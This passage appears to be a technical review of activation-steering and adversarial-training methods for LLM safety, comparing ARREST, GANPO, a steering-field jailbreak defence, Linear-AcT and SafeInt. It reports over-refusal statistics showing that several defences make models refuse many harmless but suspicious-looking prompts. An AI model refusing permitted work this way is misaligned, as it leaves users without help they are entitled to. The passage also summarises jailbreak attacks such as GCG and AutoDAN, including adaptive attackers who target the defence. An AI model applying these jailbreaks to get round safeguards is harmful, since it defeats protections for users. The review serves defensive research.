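If the judge is reliable, ARREST cut the share of AdvBench replies with no sign of refusal from at least 69% to at most 20%. Its gap to the chat sibling could be anywhere from zero to about 20 points on AdvBench, and is small on MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. Dasgupta and colleagues could give exact figures by counting how many replies without a refusal phrase the judge classed as soft refusals.

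It is harder to tell whether the judge is reliable. In their checklist, Dasgupta and colleagues describe the scoring only as prompt engineering with GPT-4.1-nano, and they publish no comparison of its verdicts with a person's. Two of the soft refusal rates, 77.70% and 90.10%, come from benchmarks with 100 prompts, where a single pass could only give whole percentages.

Such a check is feasible. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which studies refusals to help people evade unjust rules, had a model sort replies into helping, deflecting and hard refusal. Two reviewers then labelled 200 of the same cases. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.89 and 0.93. Agreement was lower, between 0.51 and 0.59, on whether a reply showed engagement, which the model reported too often. A judge of soft refusals has to make a similar distinction, between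 a considered explanation and a reply that merely sounds concerned.

### Evasions among the sample replies

Dasgupta and colleagues print LLaMA-3.1-8B's replies to three AdvBench requests, which give some idea of what the metrics count. The first request is for a message encouraging someone to commit suicide. With either variant of ARREST, the model says that suicide should not be taken lightly and suggests a mental health professional. Both replies are good soft refusals, and more useful to a person in distress than the reply from the model's chat version, which says it can't provide information on harmful activities.

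The second request is for a way to steal someone's intellectual property. With plain ARREST, the model replies, "I'm not sure if I can use their work without their permission." The contrastive variant's reply is similar. Neither reply explains how to do this or refuses to. The model seems to have continued in the voice of the person asking, as a base model might.

The third request is for tips on a cyberbullying campaign against a specific person. Plain ARREST's reply is a soft refusal that points out cyberbullying is against the law, but it opens with "I am sorry to hear that", as if the user were the victim. The contrastive variant's reply includes "I've been thinking about starting a campaign against the bullies." Of the six ARREST replies, three are recognisable refusals and three are evasions. Most importantly, none of them helps with the request, but half don't fit the description of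 context-aware refusals, even though the researchers chose the examples.

Some of the unedited model's replies are also non-answers. Its reply on intellectual property is "Just ask them to help you", and on cyberbullying it says it wants to start a campaign against someone who is bullying it. On the first request, it adds a further demand to the prompt instead of writing the message. A phrase list would presumably count all three as successful attacks, but none would be of much use to an attacker. Other unedited replies do comply (Qwen2.5-7B wrote the threatening letter), so the attack success rates of base models mix real compliance with rambling. Part of ARREST's improvement could come from replacing one kind of non-answer with another.

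The sibling's reply on intellectual property shows the reverse problem. It says that theft should not be attempted, then offers "a general overview" of how it can happen. The reply could count as a refusal, depending on the phrase list. Neither of ARREST's metrics measures whether a reply contains harmful information, so neither would penalise the overview.

The judge also seems to count many replies that only fail to answer as soft refusals. It gave that label to 75.00% of the unedited LLaMA-3.1-8B's AdvBench replies, compared with 80.38% for contrastive ARREST. The unedited model is a base model with no safety tuning, and its sample replies make it hard to believe that it declined three in four requests with an explanation.

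### Generators trained on other requests

As with factual questions, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a generator on each benchmark and tested it on the others. The results below are attack success rates. They appear to be for contrastive ARREST on LLaMA-2-7B, because the diagonal values match the main results for that method and model.

| Trained on | MaliciousInstruct | TrustLLM | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
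|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 53.00 | 70.35 | 84.04 | 83.00 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 19.00 | 20.02 | 30.38 | 28.00 |
| TrustLLM | 15.00 | 37.39 | 25.77 | 24.00 |
| AdvBench | 21.00 | 18.91 | 45.96 | 30.00 |
| JailbreakBench | 10.00 | 19.68 | 30.38 | 42.00 |

A generator trained on AdvBench cut attack success on TrustLLM to 18.91%, about half the 37.39% for the generator trained on TrustLLM. Dasgupta and colleagues take this as evidence that ARREST handles new kinds of request well. Oddly, though, in 11 of the 12 possible transfers, a generator trained on a different benchmark did better than the one trained on the test benchmark.

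The generator trained on TrustLLM had the highest attack success of the four on TrustLLM itself, although training on similar requests should help, or at worst make no difference. Poor training data can't explain this, because the same generator had the lowest attack success on AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The three generators trained on other data scored within about a point of one another on TrustLLM.

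More likely, the numbers on and off the diagonal come from different runs. The diagonal numbers already appear in Dasgupta's thesis of June 2025, whose list of figures includes no transfer test for ARREST. If the later runs used another layer, longer training or different test prompts, the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. Rerunning the four native tests with the later settings would settle this, and might show that the main results understate what ARREST can do.

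Generators trained on as few as 100 requests lowered attack success on requests from other sources by 32 to 59 points relative to the unedited model. They must have learned something general about refusing, not just memorised individual prompts. However, every benchmark here contains only harmful requests, so a generator that made the model refuse everything would transfer just as well.

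## Adversarial training in preference tuning and jailbreak defence

In ARE and ARREST, a discriminator evaluates edited activations, and the generator learns where to move them by being trained to fool it. Two methods from 2026 use the adversary differently. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces GANPO (generative adversarial network preference optimization), which uses discriminators to keep a model's activations close to their original distribution while the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) trains a jailbreak defence on activations that it currently handles badly. The adversary searches for these activations rather than evaluating edits.

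### Preference tuning and its reference model

Offline preference tuning works from a fixed dataset. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, and the model being tuned, called the policy, writes no replies of its own during training. DPO, the best-known method of this kind, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

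where π_θ is the probability that the policy gives to a reply and π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually the same model before tuning. At the start the two models agree and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1, the value used for GANPO.

The ratios discourage the policy from drifting far from the reference, but they measure drift in the probabilities of tokens. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is a crude measure of meaning. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" have no words in common but mean much the same, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" differ by one letter. They therefore add a penalty on the difference between the two models' activations:

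$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{D}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here p_θ and p_ref are the distributions of final-layer hidden states in the policy and the reference, 𝔻 is a divergence between them, and λ is 1 in every experiment.

Using the final layer creates some tension between the two terms. The model computes its next-token probabilities directly from that layer, so if the policy had the same output weights as the reference and matched its hidden states at every token, it would make the same predictions and have learned nothing from the preferences. Matching the overall distribution of hidden states is a looser requirement that leaves the policy some room to change.

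### What each discriminator compares

For every example, GANPO runs both models on both replies. This produces four sets of hidden states, h⁺_ref and h⁺_θ for the preferred reply and h⁻_ref and h⁻_θ for the rejected one. A positive discriminator compares the two models on preferred replies, and a negative discriminator compares them on rejected replies.

A discriminator gives each sequence of hidden states an unbounded score C(h) and compares it with the average score of the opposing group. For a sequence from the policy, the probability of being genuine is

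$$\tilde{D}(h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(C(h) - m_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where m_ref is the reference's average score. If that average is 3 and the policy's sequence scores 1, the result is sigmoid(−2), or about 0.12. For sequences from the reference, the discriminator subtracts the policy's average instead. Jiang and colleagues chose this variant, known as a relativistic average GAN, because ordinary GANs are unstable in training.

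Hidden states have no formula for their density, so nobody can compute the divergence directly. The discriminator estimates it, much as it does in Goodfellow and colleagues' proof. Let BCE(a, b) be the cross-entropy loss of a discriminator that should score a above b. Then

$$\mathbb{D}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) = \log 4 - \min_C \mathrm{BCE}_C\left(h_{\mathrm{ref}}, h_\theta\right)$$

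If even the best discriminator can only guess, its loss is log 4 and the divergence is zero. A policy that makes the best discriminator's loss larger is therefore reducing the divergence. The policy's adversarial loss applies this to both kinds of reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\mathrm{BCE}_{\mathrm{pos}}\left(h^+_{\mathrm{ref}}, h^+_\theta\right) - \mathrm{BCE}_{\mathrm{neg}}\left(h^-_{\mathrm{ref}}, h^-_\theta\right)$$

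These two terms only reward the policy for staying near the reference, so the second rewards it for processing even rejected replies as the reference does. DPO trains the policy to prefer the better reply.

That division of labour would be clean if the discriminators did nothing else, but Jiang and colleagues give each of them an extra task. The positive discriminator minimises

$$\mathrm{BCE}_{\mathrm{pos}}\left(h^+_{\mathrm{ref}}, h^+_\theta\right) + \mathrm{BCE}_{\mathrm{pos}}\left(h^+_\theta, h^-_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

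so it learns to rank the reference's states on preferred replies first, the policy's states on preferred replies next, and the reference's states on rejected replies last. The negative discriminator learns the mirror image, with the reference's states on rejected replies at the top.

With the extra task, fooling the discriminators is no longer exactly equivalent to minimising the divergence. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, the reference's states follow N(2, 1) on preferred replies and N(−2, 1) on rejected ones, and the policy already matches the reference on preferred replies. A discriminator that only had to separate the two models would give every state the same score, and the policy would receive no gradient. The extra task still rewards the discriminator for scoring states near 2 higher than states near −2. The policy can then gain by moving its states on preferred replies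 past 2, further from the rejected replies, while the negative discriminator pushes its states on rejected replies the other way.

Jiang and colleagues describe the adversarial loss as a constraint on structure, while DPO handles correctness. On this analysis, the adversarial loss also carries some preference information, and their training curves are consistent with this. The margin, the quantity inside the sigmoid in DPO's loss, is zero when the policy equals the reference, so a term that only kept the policy close to the reference should make margins smaller. They found larger margins with GANPO than without it on both models they tested.

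### Holding activations in place

Training changes the weights of the policy and the two discriminators. As in ARE, the language model is the generator. The discriminators aren't needed after training, so the model runs without an editor and at its original speed. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single language model as both generator and discriminator, relying on the model's own reasoning to discriminate instead of on a small separate classifier.

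GANPO uses its reference for almost the opposite purpose from ARREST. ARREST trains a generator to bring two separate distributions together. In DPO, the policy normally starts as a copy of the reference, so the two distributions are initially identical, and GANPO uses discriminators to limit how far they separate. GANPO doesn't need to learn a transport map, and the ambiguity between different maps matters less because each activation starts in the right place.

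Jiang and colleagues argue against using a stronger model's activations as the reference. If the two models differ too much, they expect the discriminator to pick up superficial differences in style and saturate quickly, leaving the policy with little useful gradient. The same concern applies to the safety-tuned sibling models in ARREST. GANPO could also suffer from saturation in principle, because its policy minimises the log(1 − D) form of the loss, but the overlap at the start of training should help.

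GANPO keeps the model it trains near a reference model. Jiang and colleagues warn that if the reference is badly misaligned, GANPO may have difficulty moving the model far enough away from it and may leave the model with the same flaws. This makes GANPO a poor substitute for a method such as ARREST, which starts from a model whose behaviour needs correcting.

### Gains over the same tuning without discriminators

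Jiang and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs. They added GANPO to DPO and to SimPO, a simpler method that needs no reference model. They tested the tuned models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges how often each model's reply beats one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives win rates corrected for the judge's preference for longer replies.

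| Model | Preference loss | Without GANPO | With GANPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B-it | DPO | 27.79 | 29.69 | 1.90 |
| | SimPO | 36.03 | 36.74 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 32.34 | 33.87 | 1.53 |
| | SimPO | 48.31 | 50.48 | 2.17 |

The paper's text gives the first gain as 1.41 points, but that is the gain in the uncorrected win rate. All four scores rose while the length of replies barely changed, so verbosity can't explain the gains. However, the gains are small, and the results have no error bars. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, an uncorrected win rate of 24% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Switching from DPO to SimPO improved Gemma's score by more than 8 points, over four times the gain from adding GANPO to DPO.

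The comparison of discriminators is more informative for activation editing in general, because it includes a version with no adversary, which replaces the discriminator with a fixed squared-error measure. All four runs used Gemma with DPO.

| Discriminator | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.76 | 27.79 |
| Fixed squared error | 22.96 | 27.03 |
| Small feed-forward network | 22.66 | 27.52 |
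| Transformer | 24.17 | 29.69 |

Only the transformer discriminator improved on plain DPO. The fixed measure and the feed-forward network both scored slightly below DPO on the corrected win rate, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Adversarial training alone was therefore not enough to produce a gain. The transformer discriminator, which has two layers for Gemma and four for Llama, takes the hidden states of a whole reply as input and can detect patterns across tokens. ARREST's discriminator has one layer and takes a single vector, so this result gives some reason to doubt that ARREST's discriminator is expressive enough, although the two methods have different tasks.

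Jiang and colleagues also tested Gemma at higher temperatures, which make its choice of tokens more random. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, the DPO model lost nearly 20% in accuracy on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions about form, while the GANPO model lost less. They also used the discriminator to rate replies written at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. Its ratings had correlations of 0.59 and 0.52 with those of a strong reward model, a network trained to score the quality of replies. For a reward model they trained on the same preference data, the correlations were 0.14 and −0.50. A discriminator trained only to tell the policy from the reference would be unlikely to track quality, so this too suggests that the extra ranking task matters. However, text written at such temperatures is often garbled, and recognising garbled text may be enough to produce a good correlation.

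GANPO and DPO scored within 0.4 points of each other on four tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The TruthfulQA score rose from 55.28% to 55.67%, or about three more correct answers out of 817. None of the tests used harmful requests, so the evidence for GANPO concerns general helpfulness and stability, not safety directly.

Adding GANPO to DPO increased training time by 4 to 5%. Adding it to SimPO increased training time by 50% on Gemma and 34% on Llama, probably because GANPO brings back the reference model that SimPO had removed.

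### A steering field in place of a fixed vector

Chen and colleagues study models that refuse a harmful request when asked directly but comply when a jailbreak disguises it. Steering defences usually learn from known jailbreaks, and Chen and colleagues began by showing that such defences can work poorly against other kinds. They trained an existing defence, AlphaSteer, on Mistral-7B and scored replies with StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful and useful a reply is from 0 to 100%. Trained on GCG attacks alone, AlphaSteer scored 8.78% on GCG but averaged 32.29% on five other kinds of attack. Adding AutoDAN to the training data cut the AutoDAN score from 35.78% to 1.89%, but the scores for the four attacks still missing from training fell by 3 points or less.

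Their own defence replaces the steering vector with a steering field, which gives a different push at each point in activation space. A small network f, called a potential, assigns a single number to every activation. Training makes this number higher for activations that lead to refusal than for others. When someone uses the model, the defence edits an activation h by repeating

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,\nabla f(h)$$

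The method moves the activation 20 times, each time in the direction in which f rises fastest. The step size η is between 0.05 and 0.2, depending on the model.

The potential is closely related to the critic in a Wasserstein GAN and has the same limit on its steepness. Its gradient edits the activation directly, whereas in a GAN the critic's gradient trains a generator that does the editing.

Suppose again that an activation is a single number, with refusals around 2, jailbroken states around −2 and harmless requests around −6. Let f be flat below −4 and rise with a slope of 1 above it. With η = 0.2, 20 steps move a jailbroken activation from −2 to 2, among the refusals, and leave a harmless one at −6. Adding a steering vector of 4 would have moved both. But a harmless request that resembles a harmful one might sit at −3.5, and the field would push it to 0.5, most of the way to a refusal.

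### The two-level objective

The outer problem trains f. Write h_r for the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, h_b for those of harmless requests, h_sim for simulated jailbroken activations, and h_other for the last two groups together. The loss, with the weights that Chen and colleagues used, is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_f = \;& \mathbb{E}[f(h_{\mathrm{other}})] - \mathbb{E}[f(h_r)] + 100\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0, \lVert\nabla f(\hat{h})\rVert - 1\right)\right] \\ & + 100\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla f(h_b)\rVert^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla f(h_{\mathrm{sim}})\rVert^2\right]\end{aligned}$$

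The first two terms raise f on refusals and lower it elsewhere. The third penalises slopes steeper than 1 at points ĥ between the two groups, which is gentler than clipping the critic's weights. The fourth flattens f around harmless activations to keep the steps from changing them, and the last steepens f around simulated jailbreaks so that the steps move them.

The inner problem chooses the simulated activations. Chen and colleagues start from harmful requests that the model refuses and shift their activations along 512 learned directions. They look for directions that have large and consistent effects later in the model and that differ from one another, and they use no jailbreak prompts. The adversarial part is that the search also favours places where f is nearly flat, because the current defence would barely move an activation there. The two problems share one quantity and pull it in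 opposite directions:

$$\max_f \; \min_{h_{\mathrm{sim}}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla f(h_{\mathrm{sim}})\rVert^2\right]$$

Once the outer problem has made f steeper at those places, the inner search looks for others. The adversary therefore supplies inputs to the editor instead of judging its outputs, as a discriminator would. The language model's weights do not change. The reference activations come from the same model when it refuses a harmful request, so the method requires a model that already refuses direct requests, but not a separate safety-tuned version. Unlike GANPO, it still runs an editor when the model is in use. Chen and colleagues report that steering takes 0.08 seconds for a single input and 1.23 seconds for a batch of 100.

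ARREST's losses depend on where an edited activation lands, but the loss for f contains no edited activations. Its last term rewards a steep slope around simulated jailbreaks regardless of which way the slope points, so only the first two terms set the direction. Training doesn't run the 20 steps to check that they end among the refusals. It also doesn't require the edited activations to match the distribution of refusals, so the method borrows from the theory of transport maps but doesn't train a transport map.

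The simulation is also imprecise. In a preliminary test, 148 to 267 of the 512 directions, depending on the model, produced a clearly harmful reply to a typical prompt. The rest presumably led to refusals or other replies, but the loss treats every simulated activation as jailbroken.

The ablations suggest that the adversarial search helps. When Chen and colleagues removed it alone, the defence improved slowly and levelled off at a worse score. A version that simulated only activations that lead the model to begin with one stock compliant phrase also did worse. In both cases, fewer simulated activations resembled those from real attacks. The measure of resemblance uses only the 20 best-matching simulated activations for each kind of attack, so it can rise while most of them remain unrealistic. Chen and colleagues say that the measure isn't a causal proof, though in their conclusion they call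 growing coverage "a decisive driver of performance".

### Attacks that the defence never saw

The main experiments test six kinds of jailbreak on each of three models that already refuse harmful requests. Besides AlphaSteer, the comparison includes three defences that change a model's weights. Circuit breakers make harmful completions produce meaningless activations, latent adversarial training makes the model robust to small shifts around its refusals, and ROSI strengthens refusal with a single vector. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over the six attacks and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused, so lower is better in both columns.

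| Model | Defence | Harmfulness under attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | 14.93 | 7.4 |
| | Circuit breakers | 3.85 | 49.0 |
| | Latent adversarial training | 5.05 | 38.4 |
| | ROSI | 6.04 | 31.4 |
| | AlphaSteer | 5.38 | 24.4 |
| | Steering field | 4.01 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 59.72 | 1.7 |
| | Circuit breakers | 5.42 | 83.3 |
| | Latent adversarial training | 6.70 | 32.3 |
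| | ROSI | 8.47 | 35.7 |
| | AlphaSteer | 5.86 | 25.6 |
| | Steering field | 5.26 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 33.27 | 4.6 |
| | Circuit breakers | 5.70 | 35.5 |
| | Latent adversarial training | 5.82 | 28.3 |
| | ROSI | 7.80 | 31.8 |
| | AlphaSteer | 4.48 | 25.5 |
| | Steering field | 4.46 | 23.3 |

The steering field cut the average attack success score by 73% on LLaMA-3-8B, 91% on Mistral and 87% on Qwen. Chen and colleagues describe attack success as "mostly below 5%". Of the 18 individual scores, 10 are below 5% and the highest is 7.10%.

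AlphaSteer's averages are close behind, but it appears to have had an advantage, because its Mistral results are identical to those from the earlier test, in which it had trained on all six kinds of attack and the steering field on none. In a fairer comparison, the version of AlphaSteer trained only on GCG averaged 32.29% on the other five attacks, and the steering field averaged 4.90%. This is strong evidence that a simulated adversary can replace a collection of known jailbreaks, at least on Mistral. However, circuit breakers did about as well against the attacks, and their usual training doesn't rely on particular jailbreaks either. The steering field's clearer advantage over them is that it refuses fewer harmless prompts.

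### The cost on harmless prompts

Refusals of the suspicious-looking prompts in the table, which come from a benchmark called OR-Bench, more than doubled on LLaMA-3-8B, rose fivefold on Qwen and rose twelvefold on Mistral. The lay summary of *Steering Beyond the Support* on the conference's website, however, describes the method as leaving normal, helpful requests largely unchanged. Chen and colleagues took 500 of their training prompts from OR-Bench. They mention removing overlap with the attack benchmark but not with OR-Bench, so refusals on unfamiliar borderline prompts could be higher still.

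Raising the number of steps from 2 to 64 reduced harmfulness but increased refusals of OR-Bench prompts on all three models, which suggests the same weakness. If f were flat around harmless activations, extra steps would have no effect on them. Apparently the activations from some borderline prompts lie on the slope, like the activation at −3.5 in the toy case. Even a very large weight on flatness can't fix this if harmless and jailbroken activations lie close together, because f would have to be flat and steep in almost the same place.

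Scores on ordinary tests fell less. No science, truthfulness or arithmetic score fell by more than 1.6 points on LLaMA-3-8B or Mistral. Qwen's scores fell by 1.5, 2.4 and 4.0 points, with the largest drop in arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence, a test that Zhang and colleagues don't clearly report for ARE. On Mistral, the StrongREJECT score for GCG was 63.34% without a defence and 7.10% when the attacker ignored the steering field. It rose to 12.55% when the attacker ran the search against the defended model, and to 15.54% when the attacker also had access to f. The defence still gave most of its protection, but the last score is more than double the figure in the main results. The test covers only one kind of attack on one model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated activations may miss jailbreaks in ciphers or other encodings.

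## Moving activations without a discriminator

An editor can also move activations towards a reference distribution without an adversary. Some methods compute the map directly from the activations' averages and spreads, and others minimise a fixed measure of the distance between two sets of activations. Most are simpler than ARREST and need less compute, so they are a natural baseline for measuring what adversarial training adds.

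### A map with a formula

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) proposed Activation Transport, which edits each number, or coordinate, in an activation separately. For a single coordinate, the map that moves values the least sends each source value to the reference value of the same rank. For example, a value that exceeds 30% of the source values moves to the point that exceeds 30% of the reference values.

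For bell curves, this rule gives a formula. Let the source have mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, let the reference have mean m₂ and standard deviation s₂, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve below z. The share of source values below x is Φ((x − m₁)/s₁), and the reference value with a share u below it is m₂ + s₂Φ⁻¹(u). Substituting the share for u cancels Φ and Φ⁻¹, which leaves

$$T(x) = m_2 + \frac{s_2}{s_1}(x - m_1)$$

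A value one standard deviation above the source mean therefore ends up one standard deviation above the reference mean. If s₁ and s₂ are equal, T just adds the constant m₂ − m₁, as a steering vector does. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that ITI and most other steering methods add a constant and differ mainly in how they choose it.

Suppose the source is N(−2, 1), as in the earlier toy case, but the reference is narrower, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Then T(x) = 3 + 0.5x, which sends −3 to 1.5, −1 to 2.5 and 0 to 3. A fixed shift of 4 sends the same values to 1, 3 and 4. Both edits give the right average, but the shifted values are spread twice as widely as the reference values. About 32% of them are more than 1 away from the centre, compared with under 5% of reference values. The best discriminator would give a value of 4 only a 0.5% chance of coming from the reference. A one-layer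 discriminator like ARREST's could not detect the difference, because the averages match.

Real activations don't necessarily follow bell curves, so the published method, Linear-AcT, fits its line to samples. It sorts the source values and the reference values, pairs them by rank, and finds the line with the least squared error. If the source values are −3, −2 and −1 and the reference values are 2.5, 1.5 and 2, sorting pairs −3 with 1.5, −2 with 2 and −1 with 2.5, and the line is again 3 + 0.5x. Because sorting creates the pairs, the original data don't have to be paired. Both lists are in ascending order, so the slope can't be negative, which rules out the reflection that an adversarial loss alone would allow.

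### One coordinate at a time

Fitting each coordinate of a 4,096-number activation separately takes only 4,096 lines, or 8,192 fitted values, and every sentence in the data helps to fit every line. A linear map that mixed the coordinates would need about 16.8 million values. It would also depend on the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together and has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Rodríguez and colleagues typically had a few hundred sentences from which to estimate these values.

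Linear-AcT fits a separate line for each coordinate, so it ignores correlations between them. Suppose two coordinates each follow N(0, 1) in both the source and the reference, but they rise and fall together in the reference and are unrelated in the source. Each coordinate's distribution already matches, so the fitted lines change nothing. More generally, stretching and shifting coordinates separately leaves every correlation unchanged, as long as the slopes are positive. If a false answer shows up only in how coordinates combine, Linear-AcT can't correct it at that layer. Rodríguez and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the restriction to straight lines.

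They handle the dependence between layers better. After fitting the first layer's lines, they rerun the model with that edit in place before fitting the next layer, so each map is fitted to activations that the earlier edits have already changed.

### Toxicity and truthfulness

The toxicity test used 1,000 prompts known to draw out toxic text, and a classifier scored the continuations. The truthfulness test was the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. To check whether the edits hurt general performance, Rodríguez and colleagues also ran each edited model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The mean shift in the table is their own simplified version, which matches only the average of each coordinate. All figures are percentages.

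| Model | Edit | Toxic text | MMLU after toxicity edit | TruthfulQA | MMLU after truthfulness edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17 | 53.1 | 21.05 | 53.10 |
| | ITI | 0.74 | 52.6 | 24.53 | 51.39 |
| | Mean shift | 0.54 | 51.6 | 25.07 | 51.81 |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 51.3 | 26.00 | 51.47 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80 | 65.3 | 25.46 | 65.35 |
| | ITI | 1.60 | 64.7 | 30.11 | 64.71 |
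| | Mean shift | 1.38 | 64.7 | 32.88 | 64.83 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.35 | 64.5 | 33.22 | 64.78 |

Linear-AcT cut toxic text by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma and 4.3 on Llama, but lowered their MMLU scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points. It also made the models slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 13.98 to 14.79 on Gemma and from 9.06 to 9.56 on Llama.

However, matching the spread as well as the average did only slightly better than the mean shift, with no clear difference in toxicity and a gain of less than 1 point on TruthfulQA. In theory, a discriminator's main advantage is that it can detect differences in the shape of a distribution that averages miss. These results suggest that such differences matter little for toxicity, at least when each coordinate is treated separately. Matching the spread did make the strength of the edit easier to set.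 When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma towards concepts such as football, Linear-AcT worked best at about its natural strength of 1, while the mean shift needed about 2.5.

### Changing a single fact

Averages are not enough for every task. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, used transport to change single facts, such as who the US president is. They collected source activations from about 100 paraphrases of a prompt, and reference activations from the same paraphrases with an instruction that made the model give the new answer. Their map, h → Ah + b, matches the averages, μ_s and μ_t, and the full covariance matrices, Σ_s and Σ_t, of the source and reference. A and b satisfy

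$$A\,\Sigma_s\,A = \Sigma_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad A\mu_s + b = \mu_t$$

where A is symmetric and positive definite, the matrix counterpart of a positive slope. With one coordinate, A is s₂/s₁ and the map is the one derived above. SAKE applies it only when a new prompt lies within a set distance of the paraphrases.

On Llama-2-7B, SAKE produced the new answer for 82.03% of reworded prompts, compared with 40.73% for a plain shift by the difference in averages. On GPT-2-XL, the figures were 84.85% and 35.45%. The contrast with the toxicity results may arise because every reference prompt leads the model to the same answer. The reference activations therefore probably form a tight cluster, and a fixed shift would leave unusual paraphrases outside it. The test doesn't separate the effect of matching spreads from that of matching correlations, but it does show that a map can match both without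 a discriminator.

### Training the maps together

Linear-AcT fits each layer in turn and never revises an earlier layer in light of its effect on later ones. LinEAS, from Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, uses the same kind of map, one line per coordinate, but trains the lines at all layers together. If ξ_ℓj stands for the edited source values of coordinate j at layer ℓ and η_ℓj for the reference values, the loss is

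$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} W_2^2\left(\xi_{\ell j},\, \eta_{\ell j}\right)$$

W₂² is a Wasserstein distance that squares how far each value has to move. LinEAS computes it from samples by sorting both lists and averaging the squared differences between values of the same rank. For bell curves it equals (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², so in the example above the loss is 16.25 before any edit, 0.25 after a shift of 4, and zero after the map 3 + 0.5x. W₂² has a gradient even when the two sets don't overlap, and using it doesn't require training a second network.

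The gradient passes back through the frozen model, so training accounts for each line's effect on every later layer. This may also correct some of the correlations between coordinates that the separate lines miss. The model's layers mix coordinates, so a wrong correlation at one layer can become a wrong average or spread at the next, where the loss would penalise it.

Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies to 2,546 difficult prompts. The last column shows a strong baseline, LoRA adapters trained by reinforcement learning with the same toxicity classifier that graded the test.

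| Model | Unedited | ITI | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.09 | 18.16 | 13.88 | 12.70 | 7.94 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.39 | 7.15 | 7.76 | 4.02 | 3.47 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.62 | 15.18 | 11.08 | 12.09 | 5.07 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.16 | 20.68 | 16.04 | 15.39 | 6.59 |

LinEAS clearly beat Linear-AcT only on Gemma, where it also edited twice as many coordinates. On the two Qwen models its lead is within the variation between runs, and on DeepSeek it did slightly worse. On these prompts, the adapters had lower toxicity than LinEAS on every model, and less than half as much on the two 7-billion-parameter models. Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as often on par with the adapters, which holds on an easier set of prompts. LinEAS lowered MMLU scores by less than 1 point on every model.

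### A frozen classifier in place of a discriminator

SafeInt, a jailbreak defence from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SafeInt*, comes closest to an adversarial method without being one. Like Chen and colleagues' steering field, it protects chat models that already refuse plainly harmful requests. The edit applies to the last token's activation h at layer 12:

$$h + U^\top\left(Wh + b - Uh\right)$$

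Each row of U is a direction, and Uh gives the activation's values along those directions. The edit replaces these values with Wh + b and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to the directions unchanged.

Wu and colleagues first trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and harmless requests. They then trained the edit with three losses. The classification loss is −log P, where P is the probability that a later layer's classifier assigns to "plainly harmful". It has the same form as ARE's adapter loss, but Wu and colleagues don't mention retraining the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues avoided this simpler scheme because they feared the model would learn to exploit accidental features of a frozen classifier.

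Wu and colleagues had a similar worry, that with little data the classifier's boundary might not match the model's own. They dealt with it by adding a contrastive loss, which pulls edited jailbreak activations towards those of plainly harmful requests and pushes them away from harmless ones and from their own original positions. For one positive example k⁺ and a set K containing it and the negative examples, the loss is

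$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(q, k^+)/0.1\right)}{\sum_{k \in K}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(q, k)/0.1\right)}$$

where q is the edited activation and sim is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. With a single negative example, the loss is 2.13 if q has a similarity of 0.6 to the positive and 0.8 to the negative. If the similarities are the other way round, it falls to 0.13.

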